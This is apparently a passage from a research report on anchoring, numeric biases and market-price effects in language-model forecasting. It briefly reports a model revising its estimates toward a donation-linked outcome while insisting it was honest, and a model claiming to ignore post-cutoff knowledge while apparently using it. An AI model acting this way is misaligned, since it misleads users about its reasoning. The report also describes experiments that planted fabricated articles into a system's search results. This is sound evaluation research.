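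If the median estimate is 380 kilometres with the real name and 520 with the famous one, the shift is ln(520/380), or about 0.31. The neutral label shows what the model estimates from the description alone, and the fourth version shows how much the estimate moves when the name changes but its fame does not. Repeating the test with many rivers would show whether the shift is consistent. Lehmann and colleagues swapped the order of names in some of their questions, but this tests the effect of position, since each name stays with the same river.

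Changing a river's name is an imperfect way to test the effect of fame, because the name also gives a model access to facts about the river. Replacing "Krka" with "River A" removes access to whatever the model learned about the Krka's length, so the estimate could change even if fame has no effect. Giving a small river's description the name "Nile" brings in the fact that the Nile is more than 6,000 kilometres long, and the model may also detect that the description is wrong. If a description is detailed, the model may identify the river even without its name.

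Researchers could reduce interference from remembered facts by comparing famous and obscure rivers of similar length, because any remembered length would then point to roughly the same answer. They could also invent a river and call it famous in half the prompts and little known in the other half. This would avoid interference from remembered facts, but it would measure how a model responds to a statement that a river is famous, which may differ from how it responds to a name that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

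## How often names and numbers occur in training text

A few developers publish their models' training text, so researchers can count names and numbers in it directly instead of relying on page views. With small models, they can also change the text and retrain.

### Why common answers become probable

The training procedure adjusts a model's next-token probabilities to reduce a penalty:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

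Suppose a certain kind of sentence ends in "50" nine times out of ten and in "47" once. If the model cannot tell from the earlier words which number comes next, its average loss is lowest when it gives 50 a probability of 0.9 and 47 a probability of 0.1. A well-trained model's probabilities therefore tend to match the frequencies in its training text.

Now suppose someone asks how many members a committee has. The correct answer is 47, and the model has some information about this particular committee. If 47 and 50 are the only candidates, the best prediction combines that information with the frequencies:

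odds of 50 against 47 = (frequency of 50 / frequency of 47) / strength of the evidence for 47

With 50 nine times as common, the results are:

| Strength of the evidence for 47 | Probability of 47 | Probability of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With evidence of strength 3, the model would answer 50 every time at the lowest temperature. This is sensible if nine in ten such committees really have 50 members, because the frequency of 50 in the text is then a base rate, but it is a mistake if 50 is common for another reason, such as writers rounding 47 and 52 to "about 50".

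The loss also doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the right one. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss treats number tokens as unstructured categories. If the text has 47, the penalty is the same whether the model gave the remaining probability to 46 or to 900.

Training a model to reason does not remove its bias toward probable answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on decoding a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. Accuracy was 92 percent when the correct message was a very probable string of text and 47 percent when it was very improbable, although the decoding method is the same in both cases.

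### Mentions and judgments of popularity

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They drew 25,000 entities from Wikidata, 5,000 each of people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. An entity's exposure is the number of times its name and remaining aliases occur in the text. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest.

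The models judged popularity in two ways. In direct scoring, they scored each entity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the scores were averaged. In comparisons, they chose the more popular of two entities, and a statistical model turned the choices into a ranking. The table gives the rank correlations between these judgments and exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Measure of popularity | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
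|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlation between exposure and page views ranged from 0.688 for products to 0.826 for locations. This supports using page views as a substitute for training frequency, but the link looks closer than it is because the sample combines highly exposed entities with rarely mentioned ones. Ranking every entity in the first group above every entity in the second, with random order within each group, would give a correlation of 0.75. Among the rarely mentioned entities, page views had little relation to exposure.

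Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. This is plausible, since a model learns from text and page views can affect it only through what people write. But the published correlations do not test this conclusion directly. They compare exposure with the models' judgments and with page views, while the conclusion also requires the correlation between the judgments and page views.

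In both models, comparisons matched exposure better than direct scores did. Mozafari and colleagues argue that comparisons reveal a model's ranking more faithfully. Part of the advantage may be statistical, because the ranking uses hundreds of comparisons per entity while a direct score is the average of three answers. The models also had to give a short justification for comparisons but not for direct scores.

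All these results are correlational. Real fame increases the number of mentions, and a model could learn about fame from what the text says rather than from how often a name appears. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency by changing the training text. They trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and asked them questions throughout training, such as which of two countries is larger. At each stage, they checked whether the number of mentions so far, position in the question or the true values best predicted the models' choices.

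The models first chose the more frequently mentioned country, a tendency that peaked at training step 200 and faded by step 1,000. They then favoured a position in the question, and finally the correct answer, provided that correct comparisons of this kind made up at least 0.1 percent of the training text. Selecting text that mentioned all countries about equally often made the early preference for frequent names much weaker. When the comparison sentences were balanced too, the preference nearly disappeared and the models learned to answer correctly sooner.

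This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early preference, though selecting different text may have changed more than the frequencies. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name, which fits the modest effect of prominence that Lehmann and colleagues found in finished models. Chan and colleagues saw the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but not every phase appeared in every task. They did not alter those models' training text, so this evidence is correlational.

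The preference can still be useful, since the correlation between a country's mentions and its area was 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Research on number frequency largely began with *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). They counted the integers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, and tested models trained on it. In the multiplication problems, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They compared accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers.

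After two worked examples, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9 percent of the multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on questions with the most common tenth of numbers than on questions with the rarest tenth. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

The study did not alter the training text, and the groups differed in more than frequency. Each tenth contained only about ten numbers, and the frequent numbers probably included small or round ones that are easy to multiply. Comparing 24 with 23 is better because they are almost the same size. GPT-J-6B was over 20 points more accurate with 24, the more frequent number.

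Later experiments support a causal role for training frequency, but mostly for kinds of task rather than individual numbers. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks at chosen frequencies into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. In small models, training on common tasks tended to overwrite what they had begun to learn about rare ones. A larger model should therefore need fewer examples of a rare task, which limits how far results from GPT-J-6B apply to much larger models.

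The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of OLMo-2-1B's training data with multi-step mathematics problems. The new model solved almost all the easy problems and 40 percent of those requiring five or six steps, far more than the original model did. The experiment changed how much training the model had in a solution method, rather than how often the number 23 appeared in its training data.

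For other tasks and models, the effect of frequency is less consistent. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on counting common and uncommon words or characters. The models did better with common items in two of the four comparisons and with uncommon items in the other two, and all but one of the differences were very small. None of these experiments repeated the original multiplication test on a leading model of 2026, so they don't show whether the large gap exists in such models.

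Frequency also relates to how models represent facts and numbers internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that models represent a relation, such as that between a country and its capital, in a simpler form when the paired names occur together more often. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues) studied nine models trained on four collections of text. The models' internal number lines were more compressed when the frequency of integers in the training text fell more steeply as the integers got larger. Models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. Both studies are correlational, and the second study's four collections are very few to support a conclusion about training text.

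In many models, the representations of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with 300 million parameters after replacing each number in its text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The repeating patterns still appeared, but a simple classifier could no longer use the representations to tell odd numbers from even ones. Frequencies alone can therefore shape a model's representations without the model learning usable facts about numbers.

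### Leading digits

Training text contains far more small, round and familiar numbers than long or unusual ones, according to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Its leading digits are also uneven. Under Benford's law, which describes many collections of real quantities, the probability that a number begins with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of numbers start with 1 and less than 5 percent start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits, instead of 10. The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers.

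To find a cause inside the models, Shao and colleagues disabled the 0.01 percent of feed-forward units that most strongly favoured the digit 1. Four models then wrote 1 less often, and some errors disappeared. One model changed its answer to an equation from 161 to the correct 16. But while 5.05 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to such equations changed from wrong to right, its accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so about 4.4 percent must have changed from right to wrong.

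This intervention shows that the disabled units affect the choice of digits, but not that digit frequencies in the training text produced the preference. Shao and colleagues say that proving this would require changing that text. A preference for small leading digits is not always an error. A model guessing the length of an unfamiliar river should favour them if river lengths follow Benford's law.

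### Round numbers and stated confidence

Models' stated probabilities cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78.2 to 92.1 percent of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Between 88.7 and 96.5 percent of the ratings were multiples of five. This preference persisted on unusual response scales.

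GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 on 42.1 percent of questions and was right on 85 percent of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4 percent and was right on 79 percent of those. Replacing these ratings with the actual accuracies would improve the Brier score on the affected questions by 0.10² = 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and 0.21² = 0.044 for Gemini.

Rounding itself reduces accuracy much less. Rounding a well-calibrated probability to the nearest 5 percent worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.025², or about 0.0006. Rounding matters more for rare risks, because 0.5 percent and 5 percent differ by a factor of ten, even though mistaking one for the other barely changes the expected Brier score.

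Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to the frequency of number tokens in training text. They found that in two open models, multiples of five received over 92 percent of the total probability of the five most likely tokens. This shows the preference in the models' probabilities, but Dai and Wang did not count numbers in the training text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared older models' ratings with the percentages in text samples that included Wikipedia and Reddit. The most common rating, 95 percent, was rare in those samples. The samples were not the models' training text, but the result is evidence against the simple explanation that models repeat the most common percentages.

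Models also favour round numbers in financial advice. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89 to 100 percent of the portfolio percentages that models recommended were multiples of five. With web search, the share fell from 89–97 percent to 63–69 percent in the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100 to 96 percent in GPT-4o. A round allocation may be sensible, so the share measures habit rather than error. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that warns models against favouring round numbers.

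The preference reverses when the task is to pick a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probabilities that open models gave to each integer in ranges of up to 100. With the ends of the range excluded, base models gave multiples of ten 0.92 to 1.12 times the probability they would have if every number were equally likely, while instruction-tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times that probability. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version chose less evenly. When Ansari supplied the start of the answer, the tuned version of Gemma-3-4B gave almost all its probability to 17 in the range from 1 to 30.

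The prompts for base and tuned models differed in format, but that is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent change. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, so tuning did not give the models a common favourite. The same kind of model writes "95" for its confidence but avoids 50 as a random number. The overall frequency of round numbers cannot explain this difference, but their frequency in each context might, because people also tend to use round percentages and to consider round numbers not random enough.

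### How models split numbers into tokens

How numbers are split into tokens can change a model's answer even when the probability of each complete number stays the same. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.40 to 40, 0.35 to 52 and 0.25 to 57. At temperature zero, it answers 40 if each number is one token. If each digit is a token, it first picks 5, which has a combined probability of 0.60, and then 2, so it answers 52.

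Singh and Strouse showed in 2024 that a leading model's arithmetic accuracy depended on how numbers were split into tokens, and that its errors followed systematic patterns, according to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026). Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition problems tokenized in different ways. The models developed repeating representations that suit addition when the numbers took several tokens, but when each number was one token, the outcome depended on the training algorithm.

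A model that writes digits in sequence can still take the rest of the number into account when it chooses the first digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a small program that examined a model's internal values predicted the order of magnitude of the model's answer with over 90 percent accuracy before the model wrote any digits.

The format of numbers in the prompt can also affect a forecast's accuracy. *PRICE* (2026) gave a model 96 past Bitcoin prices and asked for the next eight. The average error was lowest, at 3.01 percent, when the researchers rounded the past prices to whole numbers, for example from 54504.0606666667 to 54504. Rounding changes a price of that size by less than 0.001 percent, so the improvement probably came from the shorter and more familiar strings of digits.

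## Crowd forecasts, question thresholds and news as anchors

A model answering a trivia question should usually ignore a stray number in the prompt. In forecasting, a number in the prompt is often good evidence, so a model that moves from 0.40 toward a market price of 0.70 may well improve its forecast. It can still err by copying the price and discarding its own information, or by hardly moving. The formula for weighing an anchor against a prior estimate requires knowing how reliable each one is, which forecasters rarely know in advance. Once enough events have resolved, forecasters can work out from the outcomes how much weight each number deserved.

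### Weighting a model against a market

Let f be a model's forecast, m the market price and w the weight on the model:

combined forecast = w × f + (1 − w) × m

A regression of the outcomes on both forecasts finds the w with the lowest Brier score. With only one weight to choose, the answer has a simple form:

w = 1/2 + (market's Brier score − model's Brier score) / (2 × D)

D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. A result below 0 means using the market alone, and a result above 1 means using the model alone. Equally accurate forecasters get half the weight each. A less accurate model gets less than half, but its weight reaches zero only when its Brier score exceeds the market's by D or more. Combining the market's forecast with that of a less accurate model can therefore still improve on the market alone, if the two forecasts differ enough.

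Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran this regression in *AIA Forecaster* for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In the system, several agents search the news independently, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final statistical step makes the probabilities more extreme. FB-Market is a set of questions from ForecastBench, and MarketLiquid is a harder set from actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology.

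| Question set | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Weight on model | Weight on market | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Market (76 questions) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.079 |
| MarketLiquid (1,610 questions) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.106 |

On MarketLiquid, the model was less accurate than the market but still received a third of the weight in the combination, which was more accurate than either alone. By the formula above, these figures imply a D of about 0.045, so the model and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the model's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

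The price was probably more useful than its small weight in the FB-Market result suggests. Alur and colleagues ran their system on these questions with and without the price in the prompt. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and the regression appears to use the forecasts made with the price. If so, those forecasts already incorporated the price, and the small weight shows only that adding it again improved them little. Estimating the right weight requires forecasts made without the price.

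A second forecast, made after the model sees the price, shows how much weight the model actually gives it:

weight given to price = (forecast after − forecast before) / (price − forecast before)

A model that moves its forecast from 0.40 to 0.55 after seeing a price of 0.70 has given the price a weight of 0.5. If the regression gives a weight of 0.67 for prices of this kind, the model has moved too little. A single forecast can't show whether a model relies too much or too little on prices. The regression weight is also only an average, so it may be too high for a market with few traders and too low for a busy one.

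### What models do with a crowd forecast

An early test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long superseded. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked each model 31 questions from a forecasting tournament, three times each. After the first forecast, they used a second prompt to give the model the median forecast of the human participants. They told it that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to balance the two risks.

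| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved, but simply averaging their initial forecasts with the crowd's would have improved them more. The differences were statistically significant, though the test treated the three runs of each question as independent. The models made larger adjustments when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. A model would have a correlation of 1 whether it always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd's forecast or nine-tenths, so the correlations don't show that the models updated sensibly, although Schoenegger and colleagues take them as a sign of it. The comparison with the average shows that the models weighted the two forecasts poorly, but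 not whether they moved too far, not far enough, or erred in both directions.

More recent results point to too little weight. On the FB-Market questions, Alur and colleagues compared these forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

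Without search, the model did worse than if it had repeated the price in its prompt, and it had no recent news to justify departing from that price. With search, it did better than the price, and adding the price helped further. With only 76 questions, the smaller gaps are uncertain. But Alur and colleagues point out the same failure to match an available price in the original ForecastBench results, where the best overall language model had access to the price and scored 0.109.

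Search does not always justify departing from the crowd's forecast either. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calls the crowd's number the most powerful single input for market questions. Murphy's system searches for up to ten steps and keeps a running record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. To test the value of this record, Murphy ran three models with and without it, always giving them the market price and access to search. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

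| Forecast on 200 market questions | Without record | With record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Price alone | 81.5 | |

Without the record, all three models did worse than the price they had been given. Murphy does not test these gaps for statistical significance, and in a separate comparison the full system's lead over the price on market questions was not significant. Still, copying does not easily explain the results, since a model that copied the price would have matched its score of 81.5. More likely, the models found news that seemed to contradict the price but that traders had already taken into account.

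Murphy does not know why the record helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. Repeated forecasts on the same question varied about two-thirds less in the Gemini models (the standard deviation fell from 0.094 to 0.030 in Gemini 3.1 Pro) and slightly more in GPT-5.4. Every run started from the same price, so forecasts that stayed closer to it would also vary less.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill when the prompt includes the market price. On ForecastBench's leaderboard in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, given the crowd forecast but no search, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index of 75.6 on market questions. The top-ranked AI system, which did search, scored 75.8. Such scores are a poor guide to how a model would do on questions that have no market.

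### When the price is wrong

Prices can also mislead. In the simulations of *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), bettors with large budgets caused lasting price errors. Such errors matter most near 0.5, where a small shift changes the apparent winner. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) notes that moving a market price, unlike spreading a rumour, has a posted cost in dollars. A large order can also move the price even if the buyer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

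A direct test of how models handle false prices would pose each question with no price, with the real price, with a price 20 points too high, and with a price 20 points too low. The anchoring index is the gap between the last two forecasts divided by 0.40, the difference between the two false prices. A high index would not by itself be a fault, because prices, like some other anchors, are informative. The test should therefore also vary signs of the price's reliability, such as the amount of money traded, or include news that clearly contradicts the price, to see whether the model follows the price less.

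### Thresholds inside questions

Some anchors can't be removed because they are part of the question, as in "Will the S&P 500 close above 6,050 on June 13?" The threshold is partly evidence, because people seldom ask about levels that the index is certain to reach or miss, so the number suggests that the index is near 6,050. A threshold is weaker evidence when a market lists a wide range of them, such as the Bitcoin market Murphy cites, which had options from below $30,000 to above $150,000.

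Anchoring on a threshold pulls the probability toward 0.5. Suppose a model's belief about the index is normally distributed with mean 6,000 and standard deviation 100, and any threshold in the question pulls the mean 40 percent of the way toward itself.

| Threshold | Probability of closing above it, no pull | With pull |
|---|---|---|
| 5,850 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 6,050 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 6,150 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

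The result looks like excessive caution. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge toward 0.5, and they think post-training is the likely cause. Anchoring on thresholds could produce the same pattern in questions of this kind. Asking the model for the index's expected level as well as the probability would help distinguish hedging from anchoring, because only anchoring moves the expected level.

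A number in a question can also be out of date. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a quantity, such as a share price, will be higher on a future date than on the day of the forecast. The question may quote the value from when it was written, which Murphy found sometimes differs considerably from the value on the forecast date. A model that relies on the quoted number then compares the future value with the wrong baseline. Murphy's system looks up the current value.

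In *Value Leakage*, the threshold came with a stake. The researchers first asked each model for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and set the threshold at the model's own median answer. They then asked again, adding that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold and to a bad cause if it was not. Another version reversed the causes. The measure was

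bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good cause's side − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90 percent of their answers fell on the side that helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58 percent. In one run, only an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that its answer was honest.

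This measure deliberately excludes anchoring. Both versions use the same threshold, so any pull toward the number itself cancels out, leaving the pull toward one side of it. The bias was similar when the researchers moved the threshold to the 20th or 80th percentile of the model's original answers.

The donation alone could create a difference between the estimates under those two thresholds. With the low threshold, 80 percent of the model's original answers were already above it, so the model mainly has to change its answer when the good cause needs a low number. With the high threshold, it mainly has to change its answer when the good cause needs a high number. Its average estimate would then rise with the threshold even without anchoring. The large difference between Claude Opus 4.8's answers under high and low thresholds is therefore not clean evidence of anchoring. Repeating the test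 with thresholds but no donations would provide that evidence.

### News and rumours

News is mainly verbal evidence. It can change a forecast by describing events, without giving a number for the forecast to move toward. This report does not count such a change as anchoring. But a news item often contains both a story and a number.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions about events in the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets from before each question's creation date. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are their average accuracies in predicting yes or no:

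| Subject (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all six subjects, the average fell from 64 to 62 percent, so news changed which questions the models got right more than how many they got right. With 25 questions per subject, the differences between subjects are only suggestive.

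Accuracy is more reliable here than the study's Brier scores. For geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88 percent of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, even with complete confidence in every wrong answer. The scoring probably treated some of the model's stated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

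In two of the study's examples, the effect of a number is hard to separate from the effect of the story around it. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. The model correctly said no without news, but said yes after reading snippets about record highs and strategists' targets of 6,100. The other asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. The model again switched from a correct no to a wrong yes, this time after reading headlines that said tariffs were likely to rise to 150 percent. Karkar and Chopra attribute the first error to recent news and the second to rumour, but in both cases the snippets also contained a number at or near the threshold. Testing the model on snippets with only the story, and then with only the numbers, would show which mattered.

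A third example, which is purely verbal, shows the effect of salience. A model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, it took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered yes. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and was easier to find in a search. Given these snippets, the model switched to that meaning and answered no.

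### Repeated coverage of one story

Ten articles that repeat one report provide little more evidence than the first. If a report doubles the odds of an event, a second, independent report might double them again, but a rewritten copy should not change them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how the number of articles affects forecasts by adding fabricated articles to the news collection that three small forecasting systems searched. The fabricated articles all supported the same answer but did not mention probabilities or markets, so the models had no forecast to copy.

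The study used 500 resolved questions and two controls that many anchoring experiments lack. The first was a noise floor, measured by running the same system twice with no added articles. Between runs, forecasts moved up or down by an average of 0.06, and 12 percent crossed 0.5. The second was a placebo of five balanced articles on the same topic, which raised the average forecast by 0.036 in the system based on Qwen2.5-7B.

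In that system, one article supporting "yes" raised the forecast by an average of 0.13, five raised it by 0.22 and ten by 0.27, so one article had nearly half the effect of ten. Subtracting the placebo effect reduces the five-article increase to 0.18. The controls matter even more for the share of forecasts that moved from below 0.5 to above it, which was 74 percent with five one-sided articles and 30 percent with five balanced ones.

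Merely having more text about an event thus seems to raise forecasts of its probability, which resembles availability bias in people. In the runs without added articles, the average forecast was 0.20 when the search found nothing and 0.46 when it found three to five documents, although only 15 percent of the events happened. That difference may arise because likely events receive more coverage. The placebo is therefore better evidence, but its effect was much smaller.

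The stated source also made almost no difference. The same five articles raised forecasts by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies and by 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites.

With news, these forecasters' best Brier score was 0.184, worse than the 0.127 for always giving the base rate and the 0.074 for the market price. Lu and Zhang built them on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at detecting when several articles tell the same story.

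### The order of search results

A system that searches also has to choose what to read. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of results affects this choice. They invented small worlds of people and events so that models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents changed. The models could make three calls to the search and reading tools before answering.

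Putting the misleading document first increased the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models.

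The cause differed between models. Putting the misleading document first often kept Claude Opus 5 from reading the correct one, which it opened in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43 percent of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 trials but often did not use it, and gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them.

Xiao and Yu call this anchoring, but no number is involved, so "order effect" is a better name. The comparison with full evidence is imperfect because providing all the evidence removed the effort of opening documents, and some of the other evidence was shuffled. The questions were factual, and the limit of three calls was tight. A forecasting system with ten or more steps has more chances to find evidence for the other side, though the study did not test whether it would.

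### Dates as cues to remembered outcomes

A date in the prompt can also affect a forecast by leading the model to recall facts from its training. This is a problem for researchers who test models on past events and tell them to ignore everything after a certain day. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check for this in *Fake Date Tests* by changing the date in the prompt. One prompt gives today's date as May 15, 2005, provides the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asks for the interest rate a year later. Another gives the same figures but changes today's date to February 15, 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from those figures.

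A model that followed the instruction should give the same distribution of forecasts for both dates. None of the three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, passed this test or a second version in which the last permitted day was the same as the real forecast date. In a sample answer to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 wrote that it was using only information from before the cutoff and forecast a rate of 5.0 percent for May 2006, which was exactly the Federal Reserve's target by then. One correct forecast doesn't prove that later information leaked into the answer, but a leak would produce forecasts like this.

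A model can fail the test without having remembered the outcome. It might associate 2030 with a different kind of economy, misunderstand which date is the cutoff, or respond to the digits themselves. To check for a general sensitivity to dates, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the supposed date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they did between real and fake dates, which makes memory of the period a more likely explanation than a response to the year as a number.

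Remembered outcomes would also distort the regression of outcomes on forecasts and prices. If a model already knew what happened, its departures from the market price would look well judged, and the regression would give its forecasts too much weight for future questions. Alur and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing MarketLiquid questions that resolved after their models' training data ended. They estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results still revealed later information, but on ForecastBench even a pessimistic correction for this changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. They also ran the system on open markets, whose outcomes were still unknown. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 without seeing the price, against 0.111 for the market, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

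## Warnings, base rates and longer reasoning as remedies

Warning people about anchoring does little to protect them from it. In experiments published by Wilson and colleagues in 1996, anchors still pulled the estimates of participants who knew about the effect and its direction. *Magic of Figures*, a working paper that reviews the human research, also finds that telling people about the effect usually fails to prevent it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, suggest that warnings fail because people rarely know how far an anchor has moved their estimate, and so can't correct for it.

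### Arguing against the anchor

Mussweiler and colleagues proposed a method called considering the opposite, in which people list reasons why the anchor is wrong before they give an estimate. If the selective recall theory is right, looking for facts that contradict the anchor should offset the bias in what they recall.

In their first study, an experimenter showed a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He told some of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks, and told the others 5,000. Each expert said whether that figure was too high or too low. The experimenter then asked half of them for reasons against the figure, before asking everyone for their own estimate of the price.

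| Figure mentioned | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate after arguing against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

The anchoring index calculated from these averages fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The drop was statistically significant, but the experimenter introduced the request by mentioning a friend who thought the figure too high (or too low). The friend's opinion is itself a hint in the opposite direction, so some of the improvement may come from it rather than from the experts' own arguments.

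The second study varied the arguments independently of the anchors. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before giving each estimate, they compared the chance with 20 or 80 percent. The instructions said that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked these numbers. Some students listed three arguments for the event, some listed three against it, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them, but neither significantly changed the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates.

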